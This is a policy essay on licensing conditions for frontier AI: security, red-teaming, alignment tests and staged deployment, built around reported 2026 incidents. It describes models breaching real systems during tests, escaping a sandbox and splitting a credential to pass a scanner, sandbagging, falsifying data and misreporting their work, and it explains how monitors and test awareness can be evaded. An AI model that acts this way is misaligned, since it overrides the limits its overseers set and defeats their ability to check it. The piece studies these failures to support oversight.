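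Under a license, the agencies could name the attackers a developer must withstand, the developer would choose its measures, and an outside team would test them. For SL3, that team could pose as a disgruntled engineer and try to remove a decoy file as large as the weights. Security is easier to test than alignment because officials can hire people to act as the attacker. The tests should be unannounced, since staff are more alert when they expect them. A successful theft would be a clear ground for refusing or suspending a license, though a failed one wouldn't show that a foreign intelligence service would also fail.

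### The 2026 breaches from test environments

Four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, starting in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

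The Claude breaches occurred in cybersecurity tests with Irregular, which builds such tests for AI developers. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the companies that left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models were told in their instructions that they had no connection. A later search by Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

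Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and it also blamed an error by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same cause. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Around the start of October, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). He adds that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that the other three companies disclosed. Irregular said that these risks call for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", according to PBS.

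A license that covers only the developer's own computers would probably not have covered the breaches that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, which happened in tests with an outside firm. Security requirements should also apply to any company that tests the model, or the authority should approve testing companies itself. Approval has an advantage because one mistake at a shared contractor can affect several developers.

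Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs, and resumed them after making changes. A new program blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment while the test is running, and alerts a person. The company moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to follow several rules:

- Keep test environments off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
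- Check that the task can be solved, because models given an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model during the test, and stop the test if the model goes outside its scope.

The second half of the first rule is the best candidate for a license condition. Reading transcripts after a test is a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. Its wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A technician can find an open connection before a test starts by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. An examiner can repeat the check on any day and compare the result with the log.

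A connection check also doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter criticizing Anthropic because the April breach went undetected for about three months and the company started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed even longer, until Anthropic identified it in August. The criticism is fair, and it supports requiring checks on a fixed schedule rather than letting companies decide when to look.

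Isolating a model's environment limits the harm it can do. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. It first viewed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it has withdrawn that view and now says that the models were reckless and explained away evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the most serious case, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. A closed environment would stop those actions from reaching anyone, but it would not make the models less willing to attempt them elsewhere.

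Some tests also need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A license would need a separate rule for such tests, requiring a written scope and someone able to stop the run.

### Tampering with training data and code

Protecting the training process can affect the model itself, because training determines what the model learns. An attacker who slips examples into the training data could teach the model to obey a hidden phrase, or to write insecure code for one customer. A misaligned AI agent that writes training code could tamper with training in the same way.

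The benefit of security depends on how likely tampering is. Suppose a developer's methods produce an aligned model 70% of the time, and someone tampers with one training run in ten in a way that always leaves the model misaligned. The probability of an aligned model falls to 63%. Perfect security would bring it back to 70% but no higher, because security doesn't improve the developer's methods.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that had accidental flaws, which let a model earn a high score by cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model tried to break out of its environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several publicly available models. If accidental flaws in training environments can cause this behavior, someone who plants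 flaws on purpose could probably cause it too.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. It restored them only after they were repaired. Anthropic also says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. A license could require a second reviewer before anyone overrides a warning.

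Some further conditions would be easy to check. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of each dataset and each version of the training code. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so an examiner can recompute it later to check for changes. The developer could also require two people to approve every change to the training code, including changes written by AI agents. It could keep earlier saved copies of the model so that it can return to one if a fault appears in training. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy in February, discarding three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its scores.

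Fingerprints show only that nobody changed the data after the developer recorded it. Developers collect much of their training text from public websites, where an attacker can plant material without breaking into anything. Defending against this requires screening the data before training, which is less reliable than protecting a file.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a security goal of preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. S. 5616 calls for standards to "safeguard" weights and other sensitive information, but it doesn't mention sabotage or manipulation. An agency could read "safeguard" broadly, but a drafter who wants to cover sabotage and manipulation of models should name training data and code.

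### The cost to outside researchers

Strict security makes it harder for outsiders to study a model. RAND's measures for SL4 include preventing third-party access, and some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to a few dozen at most. Researchers who examine a model's internals need more access than a chat window gives them, and they are among the people most likely to find a fault that the developer missed. Following rules like Anthropic's for outside testers also costs money, and large testing companies can afford this more easily than a university group can.

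As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting the developer's own staff work with the weights through restricted software instead of giving them a copy. Outside researchers could work in a similar way, sending in experiments for the developer to run on its own secured machines, with only the results leaving. Results are tiny compared with the weights, so a limit on outgoing data would barely affect them. However, the developer would see every experiment and could delay those it finds inconvenient.

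A developer can give outsiders access and maintain security if it wants to. For example, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation of its incidents by METR, for an initial term of eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. Under a license, such access shouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill, because a developer could cite security to keep out its critics. The authority could require a minimum level of access for vetted researchers and settle disputes when a developer refuses access.

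RAND's SL4 measures include putting leak prevention above other organizational goals and occasionally testing employees' integrity. A security team that follows them could treat an engineer's report of a safety problem as a leak, so the license should state that reports to the licensing authority never count as security breaches.

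## Red-teaming and alignment tests before release

Good security lets a developer withhold a model, but someone must first find a reason to withhold it, usually through red-teaming. A license condition that requires only "red-teaming" doesn't specify what the testers look for, who they are, what they can access, when they start, how long they have, or what happens if they find a problem, so a developer could comply with an afternoon of minimal testing.

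### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Much of the testing in the Senate texts concerns capability, or what a model can do when asked. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took control of a simulated, well-defended company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and given them the goal of taking control.

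Officials can learn a lot about what a thief could do with a model's weights by testing whether the model can attack a simulated network, but they learn almost nothing about its alignment. An aligned model should carry out the attack when authorized testers ask it to, and a misaligned model of equal skill would do the same. Both would get the same score, so the score isn't evidence of whether a model is aligned. The same is true of a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A license should still require these tests, because officials need them to decide how much security and monitoring a model requires.

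A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instruct the model to sandbag, it can do so without its monitors noticing. Transformer quotes the company's admission that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", and an OpenAI researcher who is very worried that it already does so on safety tasks.

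GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. The results could also differ because the two evaluators wrote different questions. Officials should at least be able to investigate such discrepancies, and S. 5616 might have prevented that.

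Some tests, such as those for prompt injection, fall between capability and alignment. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will follow them. Gray Swan, a security testing company, estimated that at least one of 15 such attacks would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are relevant to alignment because a hijacked model no longer does what its user intends. But a model pursuing unintended goals might still reliably ignore injected instructions, so a good score doesn't rule out misalignment.

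### Tests of the model's own conduct

Testers assess a model's conduct by giving it an ordinary task, putting an obstacle or a temptation in its way, and recording what it does unprompted. OpenAI built one such test after its models breached Hugging Face. It took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted another copy of the answer in a nearby system outside the assignment. An aligned model should leave that system alone, however often it fails at the real problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time.

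The table shows how the two models did on eight conduct tests. OpenAI ran the first six, AISI ran the seventh, and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, ran the last.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked command | Retrying or evading a refusal by a second, supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| Warning | Looking for a way around a barrier, such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
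| Planted target | Attacking a system outside the assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions posted on a simulated board | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replayed employee tasks | Doing something a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Unrequested attack | Completing an attack on software outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |
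| False data | Falsifying labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

GPT-6 Astra looks much better aligned than its predecessor on every test except AISI's, where it looks worse. AISI gave the models simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The models could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the 29.2% and 6.3% in the table, and that GPT-5.5, an even older model, never completed a supply chain attack.

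OpenAI gives a lower count for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs, presumably from a different version of the test. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, the count fell to 2 of 500. So the model mostly obeys stated limits but is much worse at inferring unstated ones. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply, and sometimes went ahead even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

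OpenAI's planted-target test and AISI's test used similar temptations but ranked the two models in opposite orders. An official who saw only the developer's results would not have known about the problem AISI found. This is the best argument for letting someone other than the developer choose some of the tests.

Both tests also grew out of earlier incidents, so they look for known faults. AISI says that spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question". One approach, which Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model depart from its intended character, rather than collecting individual bad prompts. This could reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only among the requests the search covers.

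The Apollo result shows why the number of runs matters. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run the scenario only 100 times, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes repeated its false claims, or withheld a correction, when Apollo questioned it afterwards. This is arguably more serious than the false labels, because a model that hides a fault is harder to repair. GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm bad data would do.

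Testers can also check whether a model sabotages safety research, the fault that could do the most damage to later models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the safety work. A license would have to specify how to count open refusals, which probably shouldn't count as sabotage because the developer can see them and respond.

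### Testers, access and time

Testing whether an audit works requires running it on a model with a known fault. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the automated graders that score answers during training, and training it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

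The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it comes from one model and four teams. With three successes out of three, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The auditors also knew there was something to find, which a team auditing a commercial model would not know.

*AuditBench* (2026) makes larger trials possible. It provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, planted using one of two techniques and one of two levels of adversarial training. The researchers also built an AI investigator that questions a model over many turns before guessing its hidden behavior, and gave it different tools to see which ones helped. They found that a tool can produce accurate guesses about the behavior and still not help the investigator, because the investigator doesn't use it well. A license that promises "access to internals" therefore also needs testers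 who know how to use them.

An authority could measure how well its testers find faults by planting some. It would give them several models with planted faults along with the real one, without saying which was which, and count how many of the faults they found. This would estimate the test's sensitivity, which pass rates don't measure. The estimate would probably be too high for natural faults, because testers can check their guesses about a planted fault against a definite description. Natural faults may be vague or appear only in rare situations.

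In practice, outside testers often get much less access and time than Anthropic's successful teams did. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, including two days of high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it used GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. In AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a team with three days could not have completed two such runs one after the other.

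A license should require tests of the model both with and without its safeguards, because safeguards can hide misalignment without changing the model. Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, which shows how the product will behave. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, which shows how the underlying model behaves.

The timing of the tests also matters. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI began to run "blocking" alignment tests before its staff could use Astra models. A drafter should copy the word "blocking." As with safety cases, testing even earlier, partway through training, would give the developer time to fix the cause of a fault.

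### Would a capable misaligned model pass?

The main objection to these tests is that a model clever enough to be dangerous would recognize them and behave well until release. There is some evidence that models increasingly recognize tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. In 41.1% of samples from Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model wrote that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's report, as quoted by thezvi.

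These figures count only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so the true rates may be higher. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and there was so little time for testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If GPT-6 Astra attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence about real use, which AISI acknowledges as the main limitation. However, some of the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had written that they were in a simulation. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will do harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

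The more tests a misaligned model recognizes, the more runs testers need to catch it misbehaving. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the others. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers see misbehavior in 5% of runs, and 59 runs give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it recognizes 99.72% of them, they need about 10,700 runs. Apollo has run tests on that scale, so this is feasible, provided the runs use different scenarios, since repeating a scenario the model always recognizes adds nothing. A model that recognizes every test, or waits for an opportunity that no tester offers, would still pass.

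According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72% of the time. When OpenAI instead replayed real past tasks to the model, a method it calls deployment simulation, recognition fell to 5.12%. The model also mistook about 5.38% of ordinary use for a test, so the replays were about as convincing as real use.

OpenAI used the same method on GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 tasks that its employees had earlier given to AI models. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of its runs, far below Apollo's figures but above the 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

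That answers the objection fairly well, but some of the drop in flags could come from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI identified misbehavior by having a monitor judge the model's written reasoning, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information there than its predecessor did. Past tasks also contain few chances to do something catastrophic, and regulators worry most about those cases.

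Surprise tests prevent a developer from training a model to pass them. OpenAI wrote its blocked-command and warning tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have learned to pass those particular tests. But a model can still recognize a test it has never seen, as Astra did with Apollo's, so surprise helps much less when a model is suspicious of every unusual situation.

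Testers with access to a model's internals can check its behavior without relying on what it writes. They can look for the internal pattern that corresponds to "this is a test", weaken it, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, some of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test. If it doesn't, the testers may have found the wrong pattern, so a worrying result is more informative than a reassuring one. These methods will probably matter more as written reasoning becomes less reliable. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it.

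Testing earlier saved versions of the model is probably the most practical of the replies. In the training run that Apollo and OpenAI followed, the model showed awareness of being tested a tenth as often at the start as at the end. If an early version deceives its testers and later versions stop just as they start to mention tests, the developer should suspect concealment. If deception falls while awareness stays flat, a real improvement is more likely. However, a fault may first appear late in training, in which case the early versions would look fine.

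None of these replies makes passing strong evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model may still pass almost as often as an aligned one. Failing can be much stronger evidence of misalignment if aligned models rarely fail. A license should therefore let officials reject a model for failing but not require them to approve one for passing.

### Can developers repair what the tests find?

A failed test is also useful if the developer can remove the fault. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents, working as automated researchers, tried to fix ten alignment failures in other models, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it and checked the scores. For all ten failures they found a method that improved the target benchmark without making the model less capable.

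Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. If a model lied in 40% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would cut the rate to 6%, while closing 20% would cut it only to 32%. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an earlier system that also reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

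A license could copy two checks from the August study. Anthropic kept some alignment benchmarks away from the agents, and the best methods improved scores on those too. It also ran the repaired models through Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. The methods still worked there, and on models more than four times larger than the ones the agents had practiced on. This is good evidence that a developer can repair a fault it can measure.

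The study is much weaker evidence about hidden faults. Benchmarks could already detect every failure in the study, and the agents worked by raising the benchmark scores. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would also do well on the withheld benchmarks and in Petri's simulations. We can therefore infer little from the study about r, the repair rate in the earlier formula, for models that can hide their faults. A useful next experiment would give the agents models with planted hidden behaviors, let the agents repair the visible symptoms, and check whether the hidden behaviors survive.

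Claude might miss a fault in the model it is repairing if Claude has the same fault. A developer that relies on automated repair should have people, or a different company's model, check a sample of the changes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: blocking and retraining

When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, it used both responses to a failed test, blocking the release and retraining. The company said on September 28 that it would not launch the model, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model acted without permission, misreported its work, and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

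*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that safety involves a trade-off. The two results may be connected, because training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks can also reward it for not stopping to ask permission.

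OpenAI blocked this version of the model, though no license required it to. The company plans to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. This retraining is more likely to produce an aligned model if OpenAI fixes the tasks that rewarded overstepping than if it only penalizes inaccurate reports.

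OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's report, which thezvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading monitors of its reasoning. If it was built from the GPT-6.1 base, these results could mean either a partial repair or a model that has learned to hide more. To tell which, an examiner would need the GPT-6.1 test results, a list of what changed in training, and new tests that were not used in training.

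The case also shows a problem with judging a model against its predecessor. Finding that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra is easy and doesn't require anyone to say how much deception is acceptable. A license could prohibit releasing any model that does worse than the last one on any conduct test. But GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed that rule too, because of the omitted obstacles. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that is no worse than its predecessor would have a 64% chance of failing at least one. The rule would work better if it covered a few serious kinds of behavior and the authority set the permitted rates before testing.

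### Wording for a license condition

A weak version of the duty might read:

> The developer shall conduct appropriate red-teaming of each covered model before release, in line with industry practice, and shall keep a record of the results.

A developer could meet this requirement by having its own staff ask the finished model some questions about weapons. It would not have to test the model's conduct, and it could release the model whatever the staff found, because it would only have to keep a record of the testing.

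A strong version might read:

The developer must submit each covered model for testing before any employee outside the training and testing teams uses it, and again before release. Testers must examine what the model can do and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave, including whether it deceives people, exceeds its instructions, evades monitoring or underperforms on purpose. The authority must choose at least one outside tester, and the developer must not see that tester's conduct tests in advance or train any model on them. The developer must give outside testers at least 30 days and access, on its own secured computers, to the version it plans to use or release, with and without safeguards; at least three earlier saved versions; the model's full written reasoning; the training record; and the means to examine the model's internals. The authority may include models with planted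 faults, and the testers must report how many of the faults they found. If the model shows any of the misbehavior listed above more often than a rate the authority set before testing, the developer must report this within 72 hours and must not release the model or use it except to study the fault. The developer may submit a retrained model once it has reported the likely cause of the failure, the changes it made and every earlier candidate that failed. The authority must then choose tests that played no part in the retraining. If the model schemed against its testers, the developer must not resume training from any saved version that shows the same fault. Passing the tests does not entitle the developer to a license.

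The numbers are guesses, and developers would object to the 30 days in particular. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra, so a 30-day test could take up most of the time between releases. Testers could shorten the delay by testing earlier saved versions during training, leaving only the final checks for the end. Clause 8 could be the most expensive, since a developer might have to discard months of training.

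If a drafter has to concede something, it is better to concede the length of the test than the new tests in clause 7, because officials need those tests to tell a real repair from one that only hides the problem.

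## Staged deployment, inside and outside the company

Tests before release can't cover everything that customers will ask of a model, so a license can also control how quickly the number of users grows. In staged deployment, the developer gives a model to a small group first, watches what it does, and widens access only if the results are good. This gives officials several chances to stop a bad model, but the developer loses some weeks or months of sales.

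### Five stages and the way back from each

| Stage | Who can use the model | What must be observed before the next stage | Minimum wait | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Named employees, with every session monitored | 10,000 tasks of realistic length without a serious incident | 30 days | Stop all sessions and return staff to the previous model |
| Trusted testers | Government evaluators and vetted researchers | The testers' written findings, with no open question about serious misbehavior | 30 days | Withdraw access; testers never hold the weights |
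| Limited customers | Vetted organizations that agree to monitoring | 100,000 more tasks without a serious incident | 60 days | Move customers to the previous model |
| General access | Anyone, through the developer's own servers | A good record in wide use, and tests with all safeguards removed | One year | Switch the model off for everyone the same day |
| Release of weights | Anyone, on their own computers | No later stage | — | None |

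In the table, a serious incident means the model deceives its users, gets around a restriction or does damage outside its task. The numbers are guesses, but a license has to specify some, or the developer will pick them after seeing the results.

The license needs a minimum number of days as well as a minimum number of tasks. A company with thousands of AI agents can run 10,000 tasks in an afternoon, but people take longer to find out what went wrong. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April breach in its cybersecurity tests, so a 30-day wait would have ended before the company knew about it. Someone therefore has to search the logs before the wait can end.

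Reversing a release also takes preparation. A developer can return customers to the previous model only if it has kept that model running. Managers will hesitate to pull a popular product unless the license already lists the findings that require it. For example, the license could require that a model go back a stage after one confirmed serious incident, until the developer finds the cause.

### The legal gap around internal use

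The release rules in two U.S. Senate bills, S. 5616 (2024) and S. 2938 (2025), would apply only when a model leaves the company, because both bills define deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company's whole staff could use an unreleased model for a year without triggering S. 5616's review or S. 2938's ban on deployment. S. 2938 would still require the company to take part in federal testing, but the company could keep using the model internally whatever the tests found.

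Read literally, the definition also treats access for ten outside researchers as deployment, but not access for 5,000 employees. This gives a company that wants to delay the review an odd incentive to skip the trusted testers.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem. In the July text, which Rep. Trahan's office published, deployment excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Act also reaches internal use:

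- A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.
- The company must send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- For very large developers, the outside verification organization must assess those risks too.
- The commerce secretary's emergency orders can restrict internal use for particular people or purposes, so an official could send a model back one stage without shutting it down.

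But nobody would need permission to begin internal use, and the emergency power applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk. Most of the failures that companies have reported from internal use would fall far short of that.

Internal use deserves its own stage because employees often give a model more power than customers do. An AI agent at an AI company may edit training code, run experiments on its successor or work near the systems that monitor it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the breach of Hugging Face added urgency to the company's work on safeguards "across all stages of the training process". That breach began in an evaluation, so a rule covering only employees' ordinary work would have missed it. It is better to start the first stage when the model can first run commands on a computer, for any purpose.

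### What internal use has shown

OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor its internal coding agents, and for a while the results looked reassuring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) covers the first five months, up to March 2026. Among tens of millions of agent sessions, none set off the most severe alert and about 1,000 set off a moderate one, many of them during red-teaming.

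OpenAI then gave some employees access to a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. It disclosed the pause in July 2026 and described two of the failures.

In the first case, staff had the model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions say to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

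In the second case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time could approve every step in such a sequence.

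OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access:

1. It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models were worse at this as tasks went on.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it and alerts the user.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

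OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In the several weeks after staff regained access, it observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

These conditions are a decent first draft for a license. The memory training probably changed the model itself, because it dealt with a cause of the misbehavior, while the monitor only limits harm. But OpenAI both set the conditions and decided whether it had met them. One miss that OpenAI rated low severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it did anything. A license should require incidents to be graded by what the action would have done if it had worked. The replay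 also used known failures, so it gives little evidence about new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra's phased release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public 27 days after a security warning about the model. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

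OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws during one internal test and built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser in another. OpenAI delayed a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions until August 28. After the blocking alignment tests, employees had a period of restricted access to the model before it was used more widely as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped its safeguards for customers, including a monitor for misaligned behavior modeled on the internal one.

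The outside testers still had questions about alignment when OpenAI began releasing Astra. The UK AI Security Institute was investigating whether the model attacks only targets it believes to be fake, and Apollo Research considered its results inconclusive. The table's second condition would have delayed Astra until the institute's question was answered, which seems right for a model with those skills.

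The limited-customer stage covered only advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI first gave access for that work to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company would not give a date for the broad release, which began two days later. These restrictions mainly protect against misuse, and customers who used Astra for ordinary office work got the same model whose alignment the testers were unsure about.

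For those customers, OpenAI relied on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it extended the monitor to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. If the task reached the model through other software, it stops. OpenAI expected false alarms, and users who see many of them may start approving everything, so a license should require a log of every override.

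Six days after the release began, OpenAI revised its safety report to stress that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model will be reliable in other settings.

### Withdrawing a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defense. Three days later the US government applied export controls that led Anthropic to shut both off. Anthropic could not remove only foreign users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

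Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

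Within three days of general access, outsiders found a gap in the safeguards that testing before release had left open. The gap concerned misuse, and the fix was a filter around the model, so the Fable 5 that returned was probably no more aligned than the one Anthropic withdrew. The episode also supports requiring licensed developers to know their customers well enough to remove one group without cutting off the rest.

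### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 10,000 monitored tasks without a serious failure. If the tasks are independent and each has the same chance of failure p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tasks, 3/n is 0.03%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At that rate, 10 million tasks would still produce about 3,000 failures.

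If a developer has seen no failures so far, the number it can't rule out in the next stage is three times the ratio of that stage's tasks to the tasks already completed. A stage ten times as large could have 30 failures, and one a thousand times as large could have 3,000. This suggests capping each stage at ten times the number of tasks already completed without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within the first 10,000 tasks of the new stage and could stop there. General access would also have to grow in steps.

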